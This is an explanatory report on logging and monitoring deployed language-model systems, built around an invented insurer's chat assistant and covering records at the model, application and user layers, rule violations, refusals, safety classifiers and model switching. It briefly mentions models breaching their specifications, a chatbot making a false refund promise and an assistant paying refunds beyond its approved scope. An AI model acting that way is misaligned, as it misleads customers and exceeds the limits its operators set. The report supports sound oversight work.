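# Logging and monitoring deployed language-model systems: the model, the application and the user

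## The three layers and who holds their records

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most people use one inside a product, such as a chat window on a company's website, and the company that operates the product needs to know how it behaves once the public is using it. Testing before release can only partly show this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, point out that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that controlled tests leave out much of what real users do. So operators keep records of live use and search them for violations, meaning breaches of a stated rule, which may be a law, a usage policy, a specification of how the model should behave, or one of the operator's own instructions.

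A deployed language-model system produces records at three layers. The *model layer* is the language model and the service that runs it, viewed as a series of calls that each take in text and return text. The *application layer* is everything around the model, including its standing instructions, memory, document search, tools, filters and permissions. The *user layer* is the person or account using the application, followed across messages and conversations over time. The *model provider* runs the model and answers calls to it, and the *deployer* operates the application, though sometimes one company does both.

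The example is an insurer whose details, including the figures, are all invented. It offers policyholders a chat assistant that runs on a model rented from a model provider. The assistant can search the insurer's policy documents and use a refund tool, which is software that pays money back to a customer. It handles 50,000 conversations a day, which produce 300,000 model calls, an average of six per conversation.

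### One message, step by step

Suppose a customer writes that she cancelled her travel cover on Monday and would like her money back.

She has already logged in, so the insurer's login service can record her account, the time, the device and the session. The model provider receives none of this unless the insurer sends it. Every call arrives under the insurer's credentials, so 50,000 conversations appear to the provider to come from a single customer.

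The application now assembles the text for the model. It puts the *system prompt*, which contains the deployer's instructions, before the user's messages. The user does not usually see this prompt. The insurer's might include a rule that a human must approve refunds above £200. The provider receives the prompt as part of the input, but only the insurer can record which version was live, who last changed it and who approved the change.

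The application pastes a few passages from the policy documents below the system prompt. The insurer can record the search query, the documents the search returned, their dates and the documents it passed over. The provider receives only the pasted passages from the search, so its copy may not show that the travel policy wording is two years out of date. This depends on where the search runs. OpenAI, a model provider, offers hosted document stores and keeps their contents until the customer deletes them. An insurer that used one would be running part of its application layer on the provider's machines.

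At the next layer, the model call, both organisations can hold the same text. By default, OpenAI generates "abuse monitoring logs" for nearly all use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which automatically score text for possible misuse. OpenAI normally keeps these logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same standard period for inputs and outputs sent through the API for its Claude models. Some customers have a *zero data retention* arrangement, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing, with stated exceptions. If the insurer has such an arrangement, its own copy may be the only one.

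At this point the model produces a request to use the refund tool, with the policy number and an amount, say £180. The insurer's application reads the request, makes the payment and reports the result to the model in a further call. Anthropic describes this as the most common arrangement, and explains that Claude receives only the tool's schema (a description of the tool and the arguments it takes) and whatever result the application returns. The provider can therefore hold a record that the model requested £180 and that the application reported success, but the insurer's payment records are the place to check whether £180 left its bank account. If a bug in the tool pays the customer twice but reports a single success, the provider's record will look normal.

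Some tools run outside the deployer's systems. Anthropic runs what it calls server tools, such as web search, on its own systems. Outside companies run other tools. When a deployer connects one of OpenAI's models to a remote MCP server, which offers tools through a shared protocol, the server's operator keeps data under its own policy. If the insurer used such a server, it would depend on two other organisations for a full account of one conversation.

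Once the refund result is in its input, the model writes a sentence for the customer. The application may filter or reword that sentence, so only the insurer can record what appeared on her screen.

One message has taken two model calls, so three like it would make up the six calls of an average conversation. A *trace* is the linked record of every step taken to answer one request. In this example only the insurer can assemble a complete trace, because no other organisation is involved in every step. But the provider receives calls from many deployers, so it might be the only organisation that can see a pattern of misuse spread thinly across them.

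### Logging, monitoring and audit

*Logging* means recording events as they happen, such as the refund tool paying £180 on a given policy at 14:02. *Monitoring* means examining records or live traffic to detect problems, as when an analyst or an automated check notices that refunds have doubled since lunch. An *audit* checks, against stated criteria, what a system did and whether its records are reliable. An auditor might take three months of refunds, check whether a human approved each one above £200, and compare the log with bank statements to find any payments missing from the log.

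The meanings of "monitoring" and "auditing" vary considerably between sources. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, including data collection, so their definition covers logging. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a "systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence" and communicating the results, and includes continuous monitoring of live applications in it. At one of the workshops behind the NIST report, a participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and the report lists the question as open.

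The narrower definitions are useful because each activity can fail while the others go well. The insurer could log every refund and never look at the log. It could also watch the log closely while a software fault drops one record in ten. Watching the log would not reliably reveal the missing records, but comparing it with the bank statements would.

### Three arrangements

Who holds which records depends on how a company gets its model. The insurer rents its model, but a company can also run its own model and chat product, or download and run a model with *open weights*, meaning one whose developer has published the trained parameters.

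| Arrangement | Model layer | Application layer | User layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs both the model and the chat product | That company | That company | That company |
| A deployer rents a model | The provider, and the deployer for its own calls | The deployer, apart from features that others host | The deployer |
| A deployer hosts open weights on its own machines | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer |

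OpenAI is the usual example of a company that fills every role. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) notes that it is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. Anthropic is in the same position with its consumer chat product. When its automated systems flag a chat as possibly containing a violation, Anthropic can retain the inputs, outputs and classification scores for longer than it otherwise would. Such a company can trace a suspicious output to the account behind it without anyone else's permission to see the records, though its own privacy rules may still prevent this.

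When a company rents a model, the contract largely determines who holds the records. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning application built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both the application developer and the model host receive users' data. Users and application developers often expect privacy from the host, but it might still process the data anonymously for safety or commercial reasons. The model's developer and host can also be different companies. Mistral developed Mistral Large, for example, but Microsoft hosts it on its own servers, where application developers call it. Customers who enable zero data retention with OpenAI become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, so an insurer that negotiates for this kind of privacy also agrees to do more of its own policing.

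Renting a model does not organize the deployer's own records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank in a position similar to the insurer's. Its mortgage assistant runs on a provider's model that the bank has trained further on its own customer-service transcripts. Months after launch, a customer who followed the assistant's guidance learns that the recommended mortgage does not suit her income. The bank wants to know which model version, prompt template and settings were live that day, and who approved them. In many current deployments, according to the paper, such facts are scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads, though it does not count the firms in this position. The bank made nearly all of the choices it is trying to reconstruct, so a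 better contract with its provider would not have solved this problem.

Ojewale and colleagues also observe that upstream providers may keep patching or retraining a model after a deployer adopts it. The insurer's records could then show that the assistant's behaviour changed on a particular day, but not why.

Hosting open weights removes that worry, since the model stays the same until the insurer replaces it. The insurer would hold the records of all three layers, and the model's developer would receive nothing. No provider would run misuse classifiers over the insurer's calls, and the model layer would have no log unless the insurer built one. However, if the deployer rents servers from a cloud company, Stein and colleagues count that company as a host that receives and processes usage data. On privately owned machines, they write, the hosts become "diffuse, small actors" and collecting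 data at scale becomes difficult.

A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". This describes the problem for a developer or regulator trying to follow a model through thousands of unknown installations. But an insurer investigating its own refunds can get fuller records by hosting a model itself than by renting one, if somebody builds the logging.

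### Where the layered view comes from

In this field, "three layers" often refers to the governance, model and application layers described by Mökander and colleagues. Their *governance audits* examine the organisation that develops a model, including its management structures, its documentation of the development process, and who is responsible for what. Their *model audits* test the model after initial training and before release for performance, robustness to unexpected input, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract training data from it. *Application audits* cover the products built on the model. They check whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended use, and they track the product's effects on people over time.

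Mökander and colleagues call the choice between auditing models and auditing applications a false dichotomy, even though harm reaches people through applications. Some problems, such as the sourcing of training data, are easiest to deal with at the model level. A test of the model alone can establish little about unjust discrimination, because what counts as such discrimination depends on context and jurisdiction. The same reasoning supports keeping records at more than one layer of a live system.

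The boundaries between the three audits are less useful for designing logs. The model audit ends before deployment, so it covers no live traffic. Continuous monitoring belongs to the application audit, whose output logs then inform the redesign of the model. The scheme has no layer for tracking a user over time. Almost all of the insurer's logs would therefore fall under the application audit.

Stein and colleagues come closer, because they sort information by who in the supply chain holds it. Model hosts usually hold figures on *integration and model usage*, such as the volume of calls by industry or region. Application developers usually hold *application usage* information, which covers what people use the product for, how much it relies on tools, and the chat logs. Information on *incidents and impacts* comes mostly from observing the outside world. Stein and colleagues aimed to show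 governments which data to request from companies and how much each request would compromise privacy or commercial secrecy. An earlier essay, *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), described a similar chain, with users and affected people as its last two links, and noted that even developers, hosts and providers have "only partial information".

The model layer corresponds fairly well to hosts and the application layer to application developers, but the user layer has no such counterpart. The later paper lists account closures among the misuse statistics, as one kind of incident data that a government might collect. The insurer needs more than a statistic, because it has to be able to see one account's requests together, such as eleven refund requests in a month that each look plausible alone. The split into model, application and user is a working division that suits people who build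 logs, and it isn't based on a standard.

### Missing standards and partial visibility

One of the main findings of Rao and colleagues is that standards of any kind are scarce here. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, was published in March 2026 and comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 staff of federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (Those figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a figure of more than 250 participants.) A literature review ran alongside the workshops. It grew from 23 papers to 87 and included nothing released after June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and the literature by theme.

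Six categories of monitoring came out of this:

- *functionality*: whether the system continues to work as intended
- *operational*: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- *human factors*: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- *security*: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- *compliance*: whether it follows the relevant regulations and directives
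- *large-scale impacts*: whether it promotes human flourishing

The categories describe purposes, and one purpose may need records from every layer. For example, to check whether it followed its refund rules, the insurer needs the wording of the reply, a record of what the refund tool did and the account history.

One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", another said it is often unclear what to monitor and how, and a third said the plan for responding to an anomaly is unclear. Some wanted a common standard across providers. Others said each use case needs its own metrics, which makes shared tools harder to build. This may also delay a common standard. For example, an insurer worried about wrongful refunds would need different metrics from a hospital worried about omitted test results.

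The other large complaint was poor visibility. Rao and colleagues cite earlier transparency research, which found that developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer learns about that use, through monitoring or from its customers, and tells them. Deployers also lack information. Participants said they could not see what outside applications do with their data, or which AI services their own staff use on personal accounts. Some of this comes from commercial secrecy, but the report also describes legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and promises of privacy to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even if both companies wanted to cooperate, the insurer might be unable to give the provider its customers' conversations for a joint investigation.

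These findings record what people said, based on the organisers' notes and chat logs rather than recordings. The number of remarks on a subject is weak evidence of how serious it is. Operational monitoring drew relatively few remarks, for example, but it includes fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure, a problem the insurer would meet in its first week. The login service, the document search, the refund tool and the model call may each write to a separate log with a separate clock. Unless they share an identifier from the start, someone will have to guess which conversation each of the 300,000 daily calls belongs to.

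## Deciding what counts as a violation and which layer shows it

A shared identifier would let the insurer join its logs, but the joined log would still show only what happened, not whether it broke a rule. Suppose one entry records a £450 refund at 14:02. It becomes evidence of a violation only when somebody compares it with the rule that a human must approve refunds above £200 and finds no approval.

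Choosing the rules seems to be the hard part of checking compliance. Rao and colleagues noticed that the problems people raised about monitoring compliance were mainly about what to look for, whereas those they raised about monitoring functionality were more about how to measure it.

### Where the rules come from

The insurer must obey the law regardless of its contracts. Data-protection law limits who may see a customer's file, for example, and the law on misleading statements covers what the assistant tells her about refunds. Some laws also require logging itself. Finding no violation of the provider's policy doesn't establish that the insurer has complied with the law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, describe the company's rules as "no substitute for legal requirements".

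A *usage policy* sets out what a provider allows people to do with its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit fraud, harassment and many other abuses that a customer could attempt through any chat window. The clauses on automated decisions matter just as much to an insurer. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in insurance without human review, including any step that would "materially affect" a person's rights or other consequential interests.

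Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a more specific list, which covers underwriting or pricing an insurance policy, deciding claims or coverage, and cancelling or declining to renew a policy. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before the insurer acts on it, and the insurer must tell the customer that it used AI. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a third-party tracker page, this version takes effect on 12 November 2026.

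The exceptions affect what the insurer has to log. Where the law permits, Anthropic allows a company to pay an insurance claim in full without human review, but a reduced payment still needs review. The requirements also don't apply when the model applies a fixed formula without judging the individual, so a £180 refund calculated from a published cancellation table would probably be exempt. OpenAI's policy doesn't list such exceptions, so someone would have to decide whether £180 is material. An insurer that might change providers should therefore record whether each decision was a full payment, a part payment or a refusal, whether it came from a formula or the model's judgment, and who reviewed it.

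A *behaviour specification* describes how the provider wants the model itself to act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and the company's *Model Release Notes* list an update to it on 18 August 2026. Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training and treats as the final authority on its vision for the model. When instructions conflict, both companies roughly rank their own rules above the deployer's and the deployer's above the user's.

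OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates hard rules from a larger set of defaults that developers and users can override. A monitor therefore often needs the system prompt to judge whether a reply is a violation. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the current weather even if a customer asks, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. An accurate weather report would break the rules of that application but would be allowed in almost any other.

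Models also sometimes violate their specifications. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models against the Model Spec and found that GPT-4o complied on 72% of test prompts and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. But the insurer should expect some breaches even if it does everything right. It can report them or add a filter, but it cannot retrain a model it rents.

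Besides the system prompt, the insurer's own instructions include the refund tool's limits, the terms customers accept and the procedure for changing a prompt, which might require two managers to sign off.

### Who is responsible for what

Both providers pass much of the responsibility to the deployer. Anthropic calls deployers "operators", and under its constitution they take responsibility for appropriate use of Claude within their platforms when they accept its usage policies. The Usage Policy extends this to actions a customer's software agents take through tools. If the assistant pays a refund it should have withheld, the insurer can't attribute the mistake to the model alone.

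The policy also applies directly to the people typing, because Anthropic counts everyone who submits inputs as a "user", including the companies that build on its models and those companies' customers. A policyholder who asks for help with a false claim could breach Anthropic's policy, and so could the insurer if it failed to disclose that its assistant was AI. Anthropic does its own detection and can warn, limit or cut off an account. The insurer's customers all reach the model through the insurer's credentials, so a customer's violation could lead Anthropic to restrict the insurer's access.

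OpenAI divides its contracts differently, with its *Terms of Use* (2026) covering individuals who use ChatGPT and similar services and separate business terms covering the API. A policyholder chatting with the insurer's assistant would normally have her agreement with the insurer, so the insurer's terms need to include OpenAI's relevant prohibitions. OpenAI offers developers moderation tools to help enforce them and keeps the right to withhold access.

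Anthropic points out that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. A widow who asks whether a life insurance policy pays out after suicide might trigger a self-harm filter without breaking any rule. The log should therefore have separate fields for "blocked" and "violation", and a person or a tested check should fill in the violation field.

Reviewers also need to record the dated version of the rule behind each verdict, because policies change. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, the earliest of which clarified a ban on tweet and Instagram generators. A reviewer who judges last year's conversation by this month's policy may find a violation that didn't exist at the time.

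### Twelve violations by layer

The table applies these rules to the insurer, whose internal rules and amounts are illustrative. The third column gives the layer where an investigator could establish the breach, and the fourth gives the minimum she would need to establish it.

| Violation | Rule broken | Layer that reveals it | Smallest record needed | What the other layers would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
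| Harmful answer: instructions for forging a medical certificate | The provider's ban on fraud | Model | Input and output of the call | Application: whether a filter stopped the text. User: who asked |
| Assistant claims to be a licensed adviser | OpenAI's ban on implying that an AI holds credentials | Model | Output of the call | Application: whether the system prompt requested the claim. User: perhaps a complaint |
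| False promise about a refund | Law on misleading statements; the insurer's instruction to use current wording | Application | Sentence on the screen; policy wording in force that day | Model: an answer that may match its input. User: perhaps a later complaint |
| Customer sees another customer's file | Data-protection law | Application | Account in the session; owner of the file | Model: an accurate summary. User: a valid login |
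| Tool pays £450 without approval | The insurer's £200 limit | Application | Amount and time of payment; any approval and its time | Model: a well-formed tool request. User: a satisfied customer |
| Somebody changes the system prompt without approval | The insurer's change procedure | Application | Live prompt; last approved prompt | Model: the new text, without its author. User: perhaps more complaints |
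| Insurer refuses a claim without human review | Review requirements of Anthropic or OpenAI | Application | Decision and its time; reviewer and time of review | Model: a reasoned refusal. User: perhaps an appeal |
| No notice that the customer is talking to AI | Anthropic's disclosure rule for consumer chatbots | Application | Opening screen of the session | Model: usually nothing. User: perhaps a customer who asks for the agent's name |
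| Misuse spread over many conversations | The provider's ban on fraud | User | Account, time and topic of each request; resulting claims | Model: acceptable answers. Application: ordinary searches |
| Coordinated misuse from several accounts | Anthropic's ban on using multiple accounts to avoid detection | User | Requests by account; a link such as a shared bank account | Model: similar calls under one credential. Application: permitted actions |
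| Shared account | The insurer's term that only the policyholder may log in | User | Login times, devices and locations | Model: nothing that identifies the typist. Application: correct permissions for the account |
| Growing signs of distress go unanswered | The insurer's instruction to offer a trained person | User | Dated distress ratings; any offer of help | Model: separate sympathetic replies. Application: whether the handover worked |

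The breach in the last row is the missing offer of help, not the customer's distress, so a log of worrying messages alone would not establish it. Behaviour specifications may contain a related rule for the model. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, with examples of safe and empathetic replies. A model could follow that guidance in every message while the insurer failed to act as a customer got worse each week.

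Some of the smallest records support only a suspicion of a violation. Two devices on one account may belong to a couple sharing a login or to one person with a phone and a laptop, and the insurer would have to ask which.

A single event can also break several rules, and establishing each violation can require a different record. The £450 refund breaches the insurer's own limit, which the payment log is enough to establish. If the customer had only asked how much she might get back, the payment would also conflict with a principle OpenAI added to the Model Spec in September 2025, under which an assistant may act only within a scope agreed with the user. Establishing that conflict requires a record of the conversation.

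### A good answer from an old document

Suppose a customer asks whether she can still get a refund after taking her trip. The document search returns a passage from the travel terms of two years ago, which allowed requests for up to 60 days after the return date. The model politely tells her that she has 60 days, but the current terms required her to apply before departure.

The call looks fine at the model layer. The input contains the passage, and the output repeats it accurately. A harmful-content classifier would not flag it, and a reviewer checking the answer against its source would mark it correct.

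The application layer shows that the promise was false. The search log has the document's identifier and date, and the insurer's document store has the wording that replaced it, which contradicts the sentence on the screen. The user layer shows a valid login, an ordinary question and, perhaps five weeks later, a complaint. If nobody compares answers with current documents, that complaint may be the first sign of a problem that has already affected hundreds of customers.

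The smallest record in the table, the sentence and the wording in force, is enough to show that this breach occurred but not why. The record would look the same if the search had returned the current document and the model had misread it, so the insurer also needs to know which passages went into the call. It helps to decide early whether a log only has to show that a breach occurred or also has to help fix the cause, because fixing it usually takes more data.

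In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website's chatbot made a customer a false promise. Jake Moffatt was arranging travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

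The screenshot Moffatt had kept and the airline's own web page were enough to establish what the chatbot had promised and that it was wrong, the two facts the table requires. The published decision does not establish how the error happened, and it does not describe the airline's internal logs or the software behind the chatbot. The conversation took place in November 2022, and the software may not have been a language model. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can be liable for a false promise in a chat window, but weak evidence about logging, because the decision does not show whether Air Canada kept a useful record or whether one would have changed the outcome. Still, a company that keeps no copy of what appeared on the screen may have to rely on the customer's copy.

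### Acceptable answers with a prohibited purpose

Suppose someone uses one account to hold fourteen conversations with the assistant over nineteen days. They ask which documents support a claim for illness abroad, what a medical certificate normally contains, and whether the insurer accepts scans. Later they ask below what amount the insurer doesn't ask for an original receipt, how it checks foreign hospitals, and how soon someone may claim again. The assistant answers every question from the published claims guide.

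None of these answers breaks a rule. An honest customer with a sick child in a foreign hospital might need every one of them. Together they would also help someone prepare a series of small false claims, and both providers prohibit using their models for fraud.

At six calls per conversation, the series comes to 84 calls. The insurer makes 5.7 million calls over nineteen days, so a reviewer reading them at random would find one from this account about once in every 68,000. Even then, she would see a sensible question about scans and move on. The application layer shows little more, because each search used permitted documents and no tool exceeded its limit.

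The user layer can link the questions because all fourteen conversations share an account. The insurer could notice the series without the full text, using only the account, the time and a short topic label for each request. The series would justify a closer look but would not prove fraud, since the account could belong to a travel agent who helps elderly clients with their paperwork. The insurer would also need to know what the person did with the answers, which is recorded in the claims system. Four claims in a month, each just below the receipt threshold and each with a certificate from a hospital that doesn't exist, would establish fraud.

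This is why the minimum record for misuse that is spread out includes the resulting insurance claims. Whether someone has violated a ban on fraud depends on their purpose, and conversation logs often contain only hints of it. Without the claims, the insurer would be more likely to accuse people who were only curious.

### From a rule to a logging requirement

OpenAI's tests of its models show a useful way to turn a written rule into something checkable. Guo and Wolfe divided the text-related parts of the Model Spec into 225 "focus areas", each based on a substantive clause. They wrote 596 short conversations to test those clauses, each with a rubric explaining what compliance would mean in that situation. In one conversation, a developer tells a model called HaikuBot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a response of one haiku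 complies.

Guo and Wolfe also tested the rubrics. For each conversation, they wrote hypothetical responses, which people labelled compliant or non-compliant, and checked whether a grader using the rubric reached the same verdict. When it didn't, they looked for the error in the rubric, the grader's reading of it or the human label. They acknowledge that the prompts are simple, everyday requests, are few relative to the Model Spec's scope, and leave out agents and adversarial users.

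Live logs may also lack information the grader needs, because they contain only what somebody decided to keep. Test conversations are written to include that information. The procedure below adapts the method to this problem, using the insurer's £200 rule.

1. Copy out the clause with its source and version date. "A human must approve refunds above £200" comes from the insurer's system prompt, so the entry also needs the prompt's version.
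2. Rewrite it as a statement that is true or false of a single event: "Before any payment above £200, a named employee approved that amount."
3. List the facts that decide whether the statement is true, and note who holds each one. The payment system has the amount and time, and the approval screen has the employee, the approved amount and the time of approval. The model provider holds none of these reliably.
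4. Invent some cases, including awkward ones. An employee approves £250 and the tool pays £280. An approval arrives ten minutes after the money has gone. The tool pays £150 twice on the same policy within an hour.
5. Give two people who did not write the rule only the proposed record of each case, and ask for a verdict. If they disagree, either the record lacks a field or the rule has a gap.
6. Remove any field that nobody used.
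7. Stage a breach in a test copy of the system. Check that the record appears and that it reaches someone whose job is to act on it.

The two payments of £150 show why step 5 is useful. Reviewers need the policy number to connect the payments, but even then they may disagree, because the rule doesn't state whether refunds on one policy should be added together. The insurer has to decide this, since it can't be settled by more logging. If the insurer decides to add them together, the requirement might be to record the policy number, amount, payment time, approver, approved amount and approval time for every refund, and to alert the refunds manager when payments on one policy exceed £200 in seven days without prior approval.

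### Rules that are too vague to monitor

Some rules will fail this procedure however carefully the insurer designs the record. One clear sign is that two reviewers disagree and neither can name a fact that would change their mind. Another is that the rule states an aim but no action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says its overarching goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" in complex situations where they may conflict, so it also gives more specific instructions.

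A rule can also depend on something that logs can't directly record. Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain recommendations. The insurer can record who opened the recommendation, how long they had it open, and whether they changed it. A four-second review of a refused claim would be hard to defend, but a recommendation left open for four minutes may not have been read carefully either. The insurer could require a written reason for each decision, but this is a substitute for the original rule, and a tired reviewer can type "agreed" every time.

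Outsiders sometimes can't check a reply against a guideline because they haven't seen its text. Anthropic's constitution refers to more specific guidelines for Claude, but in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises that section as "very brief and abstract", with only a few broad examples.

Some rules are vague for good reason. Anthropic accepts that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but it generally prefers to cultivate judgment because rules often fail to anticipate situations. It favours firm rules where mistakes would be so severe that predictability is critical, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The insurer could divide its rules in a similar way. Rules on payments and access to files need conditions that a machine can check. "Be kind to bereaved customers" can stay as it is, with experienced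 staff reading a sample of conversations to see whether it is followed.

A rule too vague to settle whether a particular conversation is a violation may still be useful for tracking the number of flags. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI's notice doesn't give the size of the increase or how many flags were correct. If flags for unkind replies doubled the day after a prompt change, the insurer could likewise restore the old prompt before having people read the conversations.

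## Recording the model layer

To connect a rise in flags with a prompt change, the insurer needs a record of every model call, with its time and exact input. The insurer can write most of each record itself because it sends the request and receives the response, but some information stays in the provider's systems.

### The record of one call

| Field | What the insurer can record | What only the provider has |
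|---|---|---|
| Time | When it sent the request and received the response | When each internal step ran |
| Model version | The name it requested and the name in the response | The server, hardware and software build that produced the answer |
| Input | Everything it sent | The readable form of any reasoning carried over from earlier turns |
| Output | The text and tool requests it received | Partial text that a safety check stopped before delivery |
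| Sampling settings | The settings it sent, plus any values in the response | The code that applies them |
| Token counts | Input, output and often reasoning tokens | Usually nothing more |
| Stop reason | The value in the response | Usually nothing more |
| Refusal | That it happened, and usually the policy area | What the safety check reacted to |
| Safety-check scores | Scores from its own checks | Scores from the provider's checks |
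| Reasoning text | A summary, where the service offers one | The full text |

The insurer should record the time on its own clock even if the provider supplies a timestamp. OpenAI includes a creation time in each response. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), an open specification for such services, adds a completion time. The sample response in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* has no time field.

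The full input includes the system prompt, the earlier messages, the passages from the document search and the tool descriptions. Developers can easily log only part of it. For example, OpenAI lets them continue a conversation by sending the new message with the identifier of the previous response. A log of that request would lack the earlier messages, which are stored on OpenAI's servers and may be gone by the time an investigator needs them. The system prompt doesn't carry over from the previous response, so two calls in one conversation can use different prompts. Each record therefore needs its own copy of the prompt or the prompt's version number.

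*Sampling settings* control how the service picks each *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the service chooses one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Under top-p sampling, the service chooses only from the likeliest tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 and 0.999 as typical thresholds. Because the choice is random, an investigator who sends the same input with the same settings may get a different reply, so the log has to include the original reply.

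Some settings have defaults that vary between models. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, accept an effort level that affects how much they reason before answering. If the insurer leaves this setting blank, a model upgrade could change its value.

Token counts take little space to store and can reveal an unannounced change, for example when replies to the same kinds of question suddenly become a third longer. But counts from different models are hard to compare. In a sample response in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the same request is 535 input tokens for Claude Fable 5 and 412 for Claude Opus 4.8.

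The *stop reason* records why the model stopped writing. Anthropic defines seven values for it, including a normal finish, a tool request, a refusal and two kinds of cut-off. The cut-offs matter to an insurer because a truncated answer can read like a complete one. For example, "You can have a full refund" is misleading if the model was cut off before adding "unless you have already travelled". OpenAI's reasoning models can use up the token limit on reasoning alone, in which case the insurer pays for a reply with no visible text.

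Different services use different names for the same event. Anthropic's value for a blocked request is "refusal", but a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records it as "content_filter". The general list in *MessageStopEvent*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, has "content_filtered" and "guardrail_intervened" but no "refusal". An insurer that changes services should keep the original value next to its own label, or refusals may seem to stop when it switches.

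### Refusals and safety scores

Refusals are also easy to miss because they don't count as errors. Several of Anthropic's models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and the response then has the same success code as any other. An alarm that counts failed calls would not go off even if hundreds of customers had their requests declined.

The response usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, and includes a short explanation. Anthropic warns that the wording of the explanation can change, so the insurer should count refusals by policy area instead of searching for phrases. The stop reason is the same whether a classifier blocks the response or the model itself declines, so the policy area helps tell the two apart. When the assistant follows the insurer's own instruction not to give medical advice, it will probably decline in ordinary words and finish normally,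 so the insurer has to read the output to find those refusals.

A jump in refusals could come from a model upgrade rather than from customers making worse requests. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that refusal rates on that model are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models.

Anthropic does not give the insurer its classifiers' scores. When a call passes, the field for refusal details is empty, so a request that nearly triggered a block looks the same as a question about lost luggage. OpenAI returns a little more in some situations. When a model operates a computer, the response can list pending safety checks, each with a code and a message. For ordinary chat, the insurer can run a classifier over its own copy of the text and log the score with the classifier's version, though every classifier makes mistakes.

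### Which model answered

The model named in the request may not be the one that answered. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 run automated checks on every request, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that many blocked requests can go to a less capable model. Blocked biology, chemistry and life-science requests currently go to Opus 5, and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, which is older than either Fable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switching from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

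In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice and a label with the name of the model that answered, and the conversation stays with that model unless the user switches back. API customers have to turn switching on, or they receive only the refusal.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A customer's question about whether her policy covers quarantine might trigger a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5 because the document search returned a long passage about infectious diseases. If the insurer's log took the model's name from its configuration file, it would still record the answer under Fable 5. If reviewers then found 100 poor answers recorded under Fable 5, 40 of which came from Opus 5, they could spend weeks adjusting the prompt for the wrong model.

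Logging software that takes the model's name from the response usually records the right model, but it can record the wrong one if it reads only the beginning. Many chat products show an answer as the model writes it. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through an answer, a second model continues from the partial text, but Fable 5's name has already appeared in the opening data. The second model's name appears later, in a block that marks the handover and in a list of attempts at the end.

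For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic's service may send later requests in that conversation straight to the second model. These responses contain no handover block, because no model declined on that turn, but they still include the name of the model that answered, and the list of attempts marks it as a fallback. That list also gives token counts for each attempt, while the main counts cover only the attempt that produced the returned message. The insurer should keep both sets of counts.

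### What separate calls reveal and hide

These records help detect changes over time as well as harmful outputs. The insurer can compare the length, refusals or tone of replies before and after an update, and the provider can also compare replies across deployers. If an insurer, a bookshop and a hospital all start getting garbled replies on the same afternoon, the fault is probably in the model or its servers rather than in three unrelated applications.

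A call doesn't normally identify the person behind it, may not show which other calls belong to the same task, and ends before the application acts on the output. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) encountered all three limits. The study defined an *agent* as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, and used two sources of data.

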